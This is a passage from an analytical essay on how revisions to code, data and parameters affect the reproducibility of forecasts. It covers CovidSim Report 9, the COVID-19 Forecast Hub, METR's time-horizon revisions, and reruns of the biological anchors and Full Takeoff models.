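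CovidSim is meant to produce a different epidemic for each seed, so randomness alone is not a fault. But getting different results from the same seed is a problem for programmers, because when a number changes after they edit a line, they can't tell whether the edit or the threads caused it. Relying on one simulation per result was a separate weakness, because readers could not see how much chance had affected the result.

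### What the CODECHECK tested

*CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes a system in which an independent person reruns the computations behind a research article, and demonstrates it on 25 publications. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, checked Report 9. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate, number 2020-010, on 29 May.

Eglen reran all the simulations on a high-performance computer at DAMTP, Cambridge's department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics, with help from Kacper Kornet. Each run produced a results file, and Eglen used two scripts from Ferguson to condense these files into two summaries. The summaries were identical to the ones Ferguson had obtained from the same version of the code. Eglen then pasted his own numbers into Ferguson's spreadsheet and got the same tables.

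A second comparison showed small differences, mostly under 5%, between the new runs and the numbers in Report 9. Imperial attributes them to the three changes in the table above. The trends and main findings were the same as in March.

The first comparison is a strict reproduction and meets numerical identity, the strongest of Axtell's standards. It showed that an outsider could run the released program and get Imperial's results. The second comparison supports the report's conclusions less directly. They held with a new population file, a new way of building the network and more runs, but because all three changed together, the comparison can't show how much each change affected the results or whether two larger effects partly cancelled out.

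Eglen did not rerun the program as it stood on 16 March, so strictly speaking, the published numbers have not been reproduced. An error that was in the program in March and survived the clean-up would have affected both sets of numbers, so comparing them would not have revealed it, and finding it would take a replication. Eglen also did not review the epidemiology, and Chawla stresses that the successful test does not show that the model is scientifically accurate.

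The preprint *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* also reproduced the March predictions, using the parameters that Imperial had assumed at the time, and then compared the model with later data. CovidSim would have forecast those data well with a higher initial R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. This suggests that the choice of R0 harmed the forecast more than the untidy code that had drawn so much criticism. But it is easier to pick the right R0 afterwards, so the result is weak evidence of how well anyone could have forecast in March.

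*CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon), Imperial's record for the files, links them to the certificate. To match the certified results exactly, users need eight threads, ten runs per result and the original seeds. Yet the instructions tell them to download the newest code instead of the version Eglen checked, and Imperial was still changing the repository in February 2023. *Geoscientific Model Development* would have required the authors to archive the exact version, and ideally the March version as well.

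The half-million figure also can't be compared with the actual number of deaths, even with a complete archive, because it assumed no measures and the UK did take measures. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, call such a result a projection and reserve "forecast" for an unconditional estimate of data that will later be observed.

### How the Forecast Hub kept a forecast

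The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. In the first month the organisers collected published forecasts and converted them to a common format. From May 2020, teams had to submit their own.

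Each team first registered its model in a short metadata file with the contributors' names, a licence and a description of the method in under 200 characters. A team that entered several models had to choose one as primary, and only primary models counted in evaluations. This prevented teams from entering many variants and later pointing to whichever had done best.

Each week the team uploaded a table with seven columns. The three rows below follow the hub's format, but the values are invented.

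| forecast_date | target | target_end_date | location | type | quantile | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-10-12 | 1 wk ahead inc death | 2020-10-17 | US | quantile | 0.025 | 4000 |
| 2020-10-12 | 1 wk ahead inc death | 2020-10-17 | US | quantile | 0.5 | 5000 |
| 2020-10-12 | 1 wk ahead inc death | 2020-10-17 | US | quantile | 0.975 | 6200 |

The target is the number of new ("incident") deaths in the week ending on Saturday 17 October. The team gives a 2.5% chance of 4,000 deaths or fewer, a 50% chance of 5,000 or fewer and a 97.5% chance of 6,200 or fewer. The first and last rows form a 95% prediction interval. A full forecast of deaths had 23 such quantiles, which make eleven intervals and a median. Separate columns for the event, the dates and the place made it unlikely that two teams would forecast different things under one name, a problem that has occurred in forecasts of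 human-level AI.

A program then checked the file and rejected it if it had the wrong quantiles or mismatched dates, or if it was submitted more than two days after the date in its name. The program did not reject implausible forecasts. Teams had to submit by a Monday deadline to enter that week's ensemble, the combined forecast that the CDC used in its public reports.

GitHub recorded when each file arrived, and a separate database called Zoltar copied the collection every six hours, so anyone could verify that a forecast preceded the outcome. A team could replace a forecast spoiled by a bug, but had to state publicly that there had been a bug and that the new forecast used only data available at the time of the original submission. The hub kept both versions but could not check the team's statement because it did not have the code.

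From February 2021, the organisers also labelled the exact state of the repository they used for each week's ensemble. Without that label, someone rebuilding an old ensemble might include a forecast that a team had corrected after the original ensemble was built.

Changes to the models themselves were less well documented. Teams could enter the date and nature of a change in an optional field of the metadata file, but the model kept its name either way. Its average accuracy over a year might therefore combine results from several different models. Requiring a version number in each week's file would have been an easy improvement, even if the code stayed private.

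The hub changed the method behind its own ensemble but kept the name COVIDhub-ensemble. Until 18 July 2020 the organisers averaged the submitted forecasts at each quantile, and from 25 July they took the median. If three models predicted 100, 120 and 500 deaths, the old method would give 240 and the new one 120. The method of another of the hub's ensembles also changed, and *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* refers readers to the metadata file for details.

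### Keeping the data as known on the day

Health departments often correct their counts because some reports arrive late and definitions change. An archive of forecasts therefore also needs as-of data, which are the counts as they stood on each date.

The hub's baseline model uses the latest weekly count as its median forecast for the coming week. Suppose a state reports 100 deaths for the first week of a month, so the baseline predicts 100 for the second. The state initially reports 110 deaths for the second week, but later finds 40 more deaths in each week, which raises the counts to 140 and 150. A researcher who reruns the baseline with the corrected data will get a forecast of 140 instead of the original 100.

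| | Error if the outcome is 110, as first reported | Error if the outcome is 150, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast made at the time: 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Forecast rerun with corrected data: 140 | 30 | 10 |

Scored against the corrected outcome, the rerun appears five times as accurate as the real forecast, although both used the same model and nobody could have known the figure of 140 in time. New models tested on past epidemics gain the same unfair advantage if they use corrected data. For a fair comparison, researchers have to give each model only the data available on the forecast date and score all forecasts against one stated version of the outcomes.

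The hub took its death counts from Johns Hopkins University and kept successive versions of them. The main study of the hub's accuracy, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, used the counts available on 16 November 2021 and left out the two most recent weeks, which were still likely to change. When a state removed "probable" COVID-19 deaths from its running total, the total could fall from one week to the next, producing a negative count of new deaths. This happened eleven times, and the researchers did not score those weeks.

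### How the forecasts were scored

The evaluation used a score that rewards both narrow intervals and intervals that contain the outcome. Suppose a team's 50% prediction interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths and the outcome is 30. The score starts with the width of the interval, 20. The outcome lies 10 below the interval, and for a 50% interval each death outside costs 4 points, which adds 40. The total is 60, and lower is better. (The evaluation uses the same example but calls the 40 points a penalty for underprediction, although the forecast was too high.)

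A team with a wider interval, from 25 to 75, would score 50 and beat the first team. But if the outcome had been 50, the wide interval would still score 50 and the narrow one only 20. Teams therefore do best on average by reporting the uncertainty they believe is right. For a 95% interval, each death by which the outcome misses the interval adds 40 points, because the outcome should rarely fall outside it. The weighted interval score combines the results for all eleven intervals with the error of the median.

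Researchers then compared each model's score with the baseline's, adjusting for some teams having forecast harder weeks or places. They studied 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and included models with complete forecasts in at least 47 of them. That left 28 models, including the baseline and the ensemble, with 1,791 files and 556,050 predictions of deaths in total.

| Finding | Result |
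|---|---|
| Error of the ensemble relative to the baseline | 0.61, the lowest of all 28 |
| Models with less error than the baseline | 18 |
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 90% |
| Outcomes inside the 95% intervals of the most overconfident model | 31% |
| Extra error at four weeks compared with one week | About 76% |

Nine models did no better than a baseline that repeats last week's number, which is a good reason to include such a baseline in any evaluation. Only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. It produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time.

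Forecasts of deaths were least accurate during waves, when accuracy mattered most. In the waves examined separately, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some states, including Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time during a wave. Case forecasts were even less accurate. In September 2021 the hub stopped including case forecasts beyond one week in its main ensemble, and that December the CDC stopped publicising case forecasts altogether.

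Because outcomes arrived within weeks, the organisers could act on such results while the hub was still running, which nobody can do with archived AI forecasts for the 2030s. But the archive helped much less in explaining why some models did better. Four of the seven best individual models used data beyond the usual counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but three did not, and the models also differed in many other ways. To isolate the effect of one data source, researchers would have to run the same model with and without it, which requires the code.

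Late corrections were uncommon. Teams had submitted or updated 230 of 3,555 files, about 6%, more than a day after the deadline, each time to correct an error in their code. The evaluation scored the corrected files. (The total of 3,555 must cover more than the 28 models, because 28 models with one file a week could have submitted at most 2,212 in 79 weeks.)

### The EPIFORGE checklist

A hub can enforce a format by rejecting files, but many epidemic forecasts appear in journal articles. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) published a checklist for such articles, EPIFORGE 2020, in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. They invited 69 specialists to rate possible items from 1 to 10, and 46 took part. They kept items with an average rating of at least 8 and dropped those below 5, and the panel discussed the rest at a meeting in January 2020. The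 group had chosen most of the items before the pandemic, although the paper appeared in October 2021.

The final list has 19 items. Authors should identify their work as forecasting or prediction in the title or abstract, define exactly what they predict, and say whether they made the forecast before or after the outcome was known. They should describe the data, how they processed them and what the model assumes, and share the data and code or explain why they can't. They should also justify their measure of accuracy and the length of the forecast, compare the model with a simple benchmark where possible, and explain the uncertainty. Other items include a summary in plain language, the forecast's weaknesses and its implications for public health.

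Item 16 is the most relevant to revised forecasts. It encourages authors who publish their results as a data file to include a time-stamped version number, and Pollett and colleagues recommend a DOI or something similar. Readers can then see when a forecast changed and whether it preceded the outcome. The checklist has no item for listing what changed in the model between versions, so a paper could satisfy all 19 items without explaining why its forecast changed. The rule on code is also weaker than those of economics journals, since authors who withhold code need only give a brief reason, such as a concern about intellectual property or misuse.

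There is more evidence that researchers use the checklist than that it helps. The evaluation of the hub's death forecasts followed the checklist. A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates used to map the risk of mosquito-borne viruses turned the checklist into a quality score, with nine criteria worth up to two points each. A paper needed at least 13 of the 18 points for a "high" rating. The score measures how well authors reported their work, so a well-documented but inaccurate map could still rate highly. Pollett and colleagues did not test whether following the checklist makes papers easier to reproduce.

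### Later hubs and the hubverse

Other organisers soon copied the hub's design, and by 2022 there were COVID-19 hubs for Europe and for Germany and Poland, a CDC project on influenza admissions, and a US hub for longer-term scenarios. Teams in the scenario hub projected what would happen under shared assumptions, for example about vaccination. Report 9 would have fitted better there than among the forecasts. Researchers continued to use the original hub's archive, as in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*.

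At first, anyone running a hub had to adapt software that the Massachusetts group had written for COVID-19. Several modelling groups have since developed the hubverse, a set of open-source tools for running any hub. The organisers write a configuration file that lists the events, places, dates and quantiles they will accept, and the tools check every submission against it. Other tools combine, score and display the forecasts. In the winter of 2024–25, the CDC's influenza and COVID-19 hubs both used the hubverse format, and the COVID-19 hub by then asked for forecasts of hospital admissions. The format also has a column for the date on which an observed count was known, so organisers can store as-of data in the same way across hubs.

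## Revised measurements that AI forecasts rely on

Organisations that measure AI revise their published results, as health departments do with death counts. In late 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026, it raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. After a correction in March, the estimate was about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file. The model itself did not change. A forecaster who extends METR's trend will get a different date after each revision, even with the same equations and opinions.

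### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. To find the human time for most tasks, METR pays professionals to work against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. The AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

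P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, and METR chooses h and β to fit the curve as closely as possible to the system's results. The 50% horizon is h, because the probability of success is one half when t = h. The slope β determines how fast that probability falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a system has an h of 4 hours and a β of 1. It has a 50% chance of completing a 4-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a 1-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. With a β of 0.5, the 50% horizon would stay at 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would drop from 1 hour to 15 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long it can work alone.

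### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of another 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. The table shows seven of them.

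| System | 1.0 (minutes) | 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

METR also ran five systems on the old tasks with the new software, so readers can partly separate the effects of the two changes. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the new software, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. Chance differences between runs affect both steps, but the comparison is still more informative than the CovidSim one, which combined three changes.

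The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest systems. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to 12. However, METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the others are estimates.

METR believes the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. If so, the revision also slightly changed what the horizon measures, so the 1.0 value for GPT-5 isn't just a less accurate version of the 1.1 value.

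### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. When the program searched for the best fit, it subtracted a penalty that grew with β². This common technique, called regularization, made every curve a little too flat (METR, 2026).

A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong system. Suppose a system solves 80% of one-hour tasks and the suite has too few long tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%. With a β of 1, the curve reaches 50% at 4 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9, the curve reaches 50% at 4 hours 40 minutes. For a weak system, which fails most of the tasks, a flatter curve lowers the 50% horizon. The correction therefore tended to lower the 50% horizons of recent systems and raise those of weak ones. It also generally raised 80% horizons.

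METR says that the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, but it shows the change for each system only in a chart, without listing the numbers. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 fell by roughly 8%, from 320 minutes (5.3 hours) to about 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system at the time, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Given the 20% limit, its earlier value can't have been much above 15 hours.

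### What the revisions do to a threshold date

Most forecasts depend more on the doubling time than on any one system's horizon. METR's January announcement gives the doubling time under both versions and for three starting years. The last two columns of the table use those values in a simple extrapolation to a horizon of 160 hours, the threshold in the small trend model from the section on ODD. The extrapolation assumes that Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on 1 January 2026.

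| Trend since | Doubling time, 1.0 (days) | Doubling time, 1.1 (days) | 160 hours, 1.0 | 160 hours, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | September 2028 | August 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | April 2028 | October 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | July 2027 | March 2027 |

(The 1.1 trend since 2019 uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

In the row for 2023, a horizon of 289 minutes has to double 5.05 times to reach 160 hours, which takes 835 days at 165.3 days per doubling. With the revised values, a horizon of 320 minutes has to double 4.91 times, which takes 642 days at 130.8 days per doubling. The threshold date therefore moves more than six months earlier. Nearly all of this change comes from the shorter doubling time, since the higher starting value alone would have moved the date by only 24 days.

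In METR's revised measurements, the doubling time since 2023 is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate about 26% higher. METR describes this change as 20% faster progress. The trend became steeper because the estimates for early GPT-4 models fell and those for the newest systems rose.

The starting year matters even more than the version. Under version 1.1, fitting the trend from 2024 instead of 2019 makes the forecast date 17 months earlier. A later start is reasonable if progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tested several measures for this and found acceleration on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that skills that are harder to check may not have improved as fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) pointed out that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent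 acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artifact.

A doubling time reported without a version and a starting year is easy to misread. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The March 2025 plot showed a doubling about every seven months. Four months is close to the figure that version 1.1 later gave for the trend since 2023.

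All the doubling times in the table are from before the March correction, and METR's post on the correction doesn't give updated ones. A forecaster who combines a corrected horizon with a doubling time from January is mixing two sets of measurements. A 20% lower starting horizon would delay the threshold by about 42 days at 130.8 days per doubling. The correction should also have lengthened the doubling time, since it lowered the measured horizons of strong systems and raised those of weak ones. Every extra day per doubling adds about five days to the forecast.

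### Choices that could move the numbers again

After finding one mistake, METR examined other choices in its method. The measurement for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because the model could already do many of the longest tasks.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
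| Rough adjustment for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |

In the second row, better results give a lower horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When a system occasionally fails a very easy task, the fitting program flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% later. Once METR removed those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% earlier. The last row depends largely on five public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the system on them.

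Each of these results is inside the wide confidence interval. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. The METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, by one of the original paper's main authors, says that many people overstate its precision.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, and outsiders have used them to test the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring about the human times, but it doesn't remove the difference between versions 1.0 and 1.1, which came mainly from the tasks. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the threshold in the extrapolation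 above forward by about seven to ten weeks. ErnestScribbler also suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could affect the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether every doubling of the time horizon represents equal progress. Using the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes a human, without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems passed through this easier range between the first GPT-4 and the models of 2025, so a trend fitted across those years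 may predict later progress poorly.

METR has meanwhile changed its tasks again. Its progress report for February (METR, 2026) described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could do almost all of it. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that they added much longer tasks and open-ended ones, such as designing an evaluation that METR's staff would find useful, which no AI system managed. Forecasters who had only recently moved to version 1.1, such as the AI Futures Project, now have to decide whether the new measurements continue the old trend or start another.

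### Scores that change when new systems arrive

METR fits each system's curve separately, so testing a new system doesn't change the horizons of older ones. Of the alternatives METR tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks used a single slope for all systems. If METR adopted it, every new system would slightly shift the horizons of all the others.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each system, and Epoch re-estimates the scores when it adds data. Suppose a system gets 60% on a test that few others have taken. If several strong systems later do badly on the same test, it must be harder than it first seemed, and the first system's score goes up without anyone testing it again. One system can therefore have slightly different scores in different editions of the index, and a forecaster who compares an old score from one edition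 with a new score from another will misstate the growth between them.

These revisions can also affect other measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam discusses forecasts that use Capabilities Index scores to extend METR's horizons. He argues that they greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. These forecasts also have a versioning problem, because a change to Epoch's index can alter a horizon even if METR has changed nothing.

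New systems have had a similar effect on estimates of how much AI development has sped up. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and METR's November report on the company gave 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes data from unreleased models. Both figures cover acceleration from all causes. The AI Futures Project's November filter also used 1.7, but only for AI's contribution.

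### What the public records contain

Epoch also keeps a database of AI models, with estimates of the computing power and data used to train them. In May 2026 its public changelog had three entries, dated June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. Most of the items concern the documentation and table layout, but two could affect someone's calculations. In 2024 Epoch redefined its confidence ratings in terms of 90% confidence intervals, so a rating copied earlier may not mean the same thing. In 2025 it changed the formula for the power used in training, to account for models from before modern data centres. The log doesn't list which models' values changed or by how much, and it has no entries for corrections to individual models.

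| | METR, January 2026 | METR, March 2026 | Epoch's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the version named? | Yes, 1.1 | No, still 1.1 | Changes have dates only |
| Are old values available? | Yes, on a separate tab | In a chart | Not in the changelog |
| Is the effect on each system stated? | Yes, in a table | Only in the chart | No |

METR did well in January, when it explained its reasons, published old and new values side by side and tested the software separately. It handled the March correction less well, because "Time Horizon 1.1" now refers to two sets of numbers. A citation of version 1.1 for Opus 4.5 could refer to 320 minutes or about 294. Calling the corrected set 1.1.1 would have prevented this ambiguity.

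Most people look up METR's time horizons on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but the page's update log is less complete than METR's posts. The log's entry for 3 March mentions the correction but not its size. The log goes back to March 2025 but has no entry for the switch to version 1.1. In August 2026 the page presented version 1.1 as current, but its FAQ still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the version 1.0 value.

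Epoch's log is more useful for finding out what a column means than for reproducing a forecast. Forecasters who use the database should archive the downloaded file with its date, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did with its death counts. They should do the same with METR's data file, because the version name alone no longer identifies the numbers.

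## Biological anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE after publication

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE forecast AI timelines from computing power instead of time horizons. They estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do nearly any intellectual job, and when developers will have that much. They measure computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and count better algorithms as extra computation, which gives a total called effective compute. None of the three has had a series of numbered releases, but the dates that people attribute to them have changed.

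### Biological anchors

Cotra wrote her 2020 report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The report forecasts "transformative AI", which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She made several guesses at the computation needed to train it, based on quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and weighted them. She compared the result with trends in computing prices, algorithms and spending.

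The report came with a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs. People identify this version of the model by Cotra's name and the year, but they report slightly different medians for it. The AI Futures Project gives 2050, the Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* gives 2052, and a later article on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 2053.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The table lists the main changes that relate to the model's inputs.

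| Change | Part of the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that automates most AI research would be enough | Size of the AI and length of its training tasks | Earlier |
| A new anchor for a scaled-up language model | List of anchors and their weights | Earlier |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Input data | Earlier |
| Investment, and AI itself, can speed up research | Equations | Earlier |
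| Training data must grow in proportion to the AI's size, not to its 0.8 power | Equations | Later |

The correction to computing prices equals about eight years of progress at the report's rate of halving every 2.5 years. The change to training data matters most for very large systems. For an AI 1,000 times bigger, the old rule requires about 250 times as much data and the new one 1,000 times as much. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew the opposite conclusion from the same finding, arguing that because animals can't easily get more data, evolution may have made brains larger than an AI would need to be.

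Cotra presented the new probabilities as rough personal expectations and described no new edition of the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's trend lines could not represent the feedback from investment to research without new equations. The 2040 median is therefore her all-things-considered forecast, not a new output of the biological anchors model. Her post also doesn't specify every input. Another commenter asked whether she still assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, having heard that newer data suggested one year.

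Cotra's main source for that input had found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, but she assumed a longer doubling time because she thought progress on narrow, well-defined problems would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Over ten years, a doubling every 2.5 years makes algorithms 16 times as efficient, a doubling every 16 months about 180 times, and a yearly tripling about 59,000 times. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the model's error to this input and notes that Cotra had said she had researched it least.

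Readers could also enter their own numbers. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* reports a median of 2036 from one such adaptation and lists its author's personal timelines separately. It specifies that 2036 is when enough computation to train transformative AI becomes available, not when such AI comes into wide use. The adapted model's date is only four years from the one in Cotra's personal update, which is not a model output.

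### What a rerun of the Full Takeoff Model requires

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it will take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His model keeps the method of biological anchors but adds feedback. As AI takes over tasks in hardware and software research, progress speeds up, and the prospect of profit attracts more investment.

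Davidson presented the work as a draft paper in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The report's web page, dated 27 June, contains Part 0 and links to Parts 1, 2 and 3 and to a folder of further materials. Epoch AI wrote the program and built a website where visitors can change the parameters and see the results.

The code is in Epoch AI's public repository *Full Takeoff Model*, whose README begins "Work in progress! I don't recommend looking at the code right now." It then explains how to download the code, install the supporting software, copy an online spreadsheet of parameters, make the copy public and pass its address to the program. These instructions are enough to run the model, but not to reproduce the published result.

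| What a reader needs | What the repository offers |
|---|---|
| The code behind the report | 692 commits and no releases; the README does not name the right commit |
| Davidson's parameter values | A spreadsheet outside the repository |
| The right kind of run | Separate commands for a best-guess run, a Monte Carlo simulation and several other analyses |
| The random draws, for a Monte Carlo result | No seed in the README |

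A commit from the time of the report would identify only the code. Anyone who can edit the original spreadsheet can change a parameter, and the repository would not record the change. To make the result reproducible, the team would have had to save a dated copy of the spreadsheet and record it with the commit and the command.

The choice of command matters because a best-guess run and a Monte Carlo simulation can give different dates. A best-guess run sets each parameter to its best-guess value, which is also the median of its distribution, but the resulting date can differ from the median date of the simulation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a simulation with 10,000 samples. This difference may explain why most sources give the model's original date as 2040 while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a median of 2043, although the article doesn't give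 a source for its figure.

### Which date the Full Takeoff Model predicts

The AI Futures Project writes that the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings, and that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for faster progress in computing and algorithms. The dates differ because the model calculates a date from its parameter values, and different people have supplied different values.

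The most detailed public rerun is John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year to match Epoch AI's newer estimates. He calls this five times faster, but it shortens the time needed for a tenfold increase from two and a half years to 11 months, which is 2.7 times faster. He also lowered the effective compute needed for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He based this change on his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admits is hard to ground empirically.

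Even the first change involved judgement. Epoch AI had estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the model can't take that rate as an input. It calculates the rate from the growth of research inputs (researchers and computation) and a "returns" exponent, which determines how much progress those inputs yield. Crox kept Davidson's exponent of 1.25 and made the inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He could have matched the same trend by leaving input growth near its old rate of 18% and raising the exponent above 6. Progress today would be the same, but it would speed up far more once AI began doing research. Crox had good reason for his choice, since Epoch AI's research supports exponents near 1.25. But the description "updated with Epoch's data" is not enough to identify the parameter values he used.

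| Date for full automation | How it was calculated | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Davidson's best-guess values | Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's 2023 settings |
| Late 2034 | Epoch AI's growth rates | Full Takeoff Model, Crox's 2025 growth settings |
| 2032 | Lower training requirement | Full Takeoff Model, Crox's 2025 training requirement |
| Late 2028 | Both changes | Full Takeoff Model, Crox's 2025 combined settings |
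| About 2030 | Mean of three scenarios | Crox's 2025 scenario average |

The last date, Crox's headline result, comes from separate spreadsheets, not from the Full Takeoff Model itself. He used them because he found the website unsuited to fine adjustments. His central scenario gives 2027–28, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035. The spreadsheets use the relationship between computation and automation from Davidson's model, but leave out its feedback from AI to research until about a year before full automation. They also track the automation of research tasks, which in Davidson's model comes one to two years before that of other tasks. Crox expects the missing feedback and the earlier milestone to partly cancel each other out.

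Citations of the rerun can easily lose these distinctions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but in Crox's rerun those numbers alone give late 2034. The AI Futures Project likewise attributes its earlier range to faster progress in computing and algorithms, but to get a date in the 2020s, Crox also needed his own estimate of how much research AI could already automate. The AI Futures Project also calls the new dates medians, although Crox's come from single runs and scenarios.

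The table also shows that each change's contribution depends on the order in which the changes are applied. Together they move the date by about 11 years. If the growth rates are changed first, they account for about five of those years and the lower requirement for six. If the requirement is changed first, it accounts for eight years and the growth rates for about three. Crox's remark that Epoch AI's data caused about half of the shift is therefore correct only if the growth rates are changed first. A changelog for a model with interacting parameters should give the result of each change alone as well as the combined result, both of which readers can get from Crox's post.

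Crox documented his work well in other respects. An appendix gives the new value of every parameter he changed, and the old value of most. When a reader asked for the parameter file, he posted a link. But he identifies his starting point only as the original interactive model, which Epoch AI had announced it was still developing. Anyone repeating his rerun should first check that the website still returns 2040 with Davidson's settings. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a code change for an effect of the new inputs.

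### GATE's paper and its live page

GATE models the whole economy. Investment in AI pays for computation, computation automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. A simulated planner divides output between investment and consumption to make a typical household as well off as possible over time.

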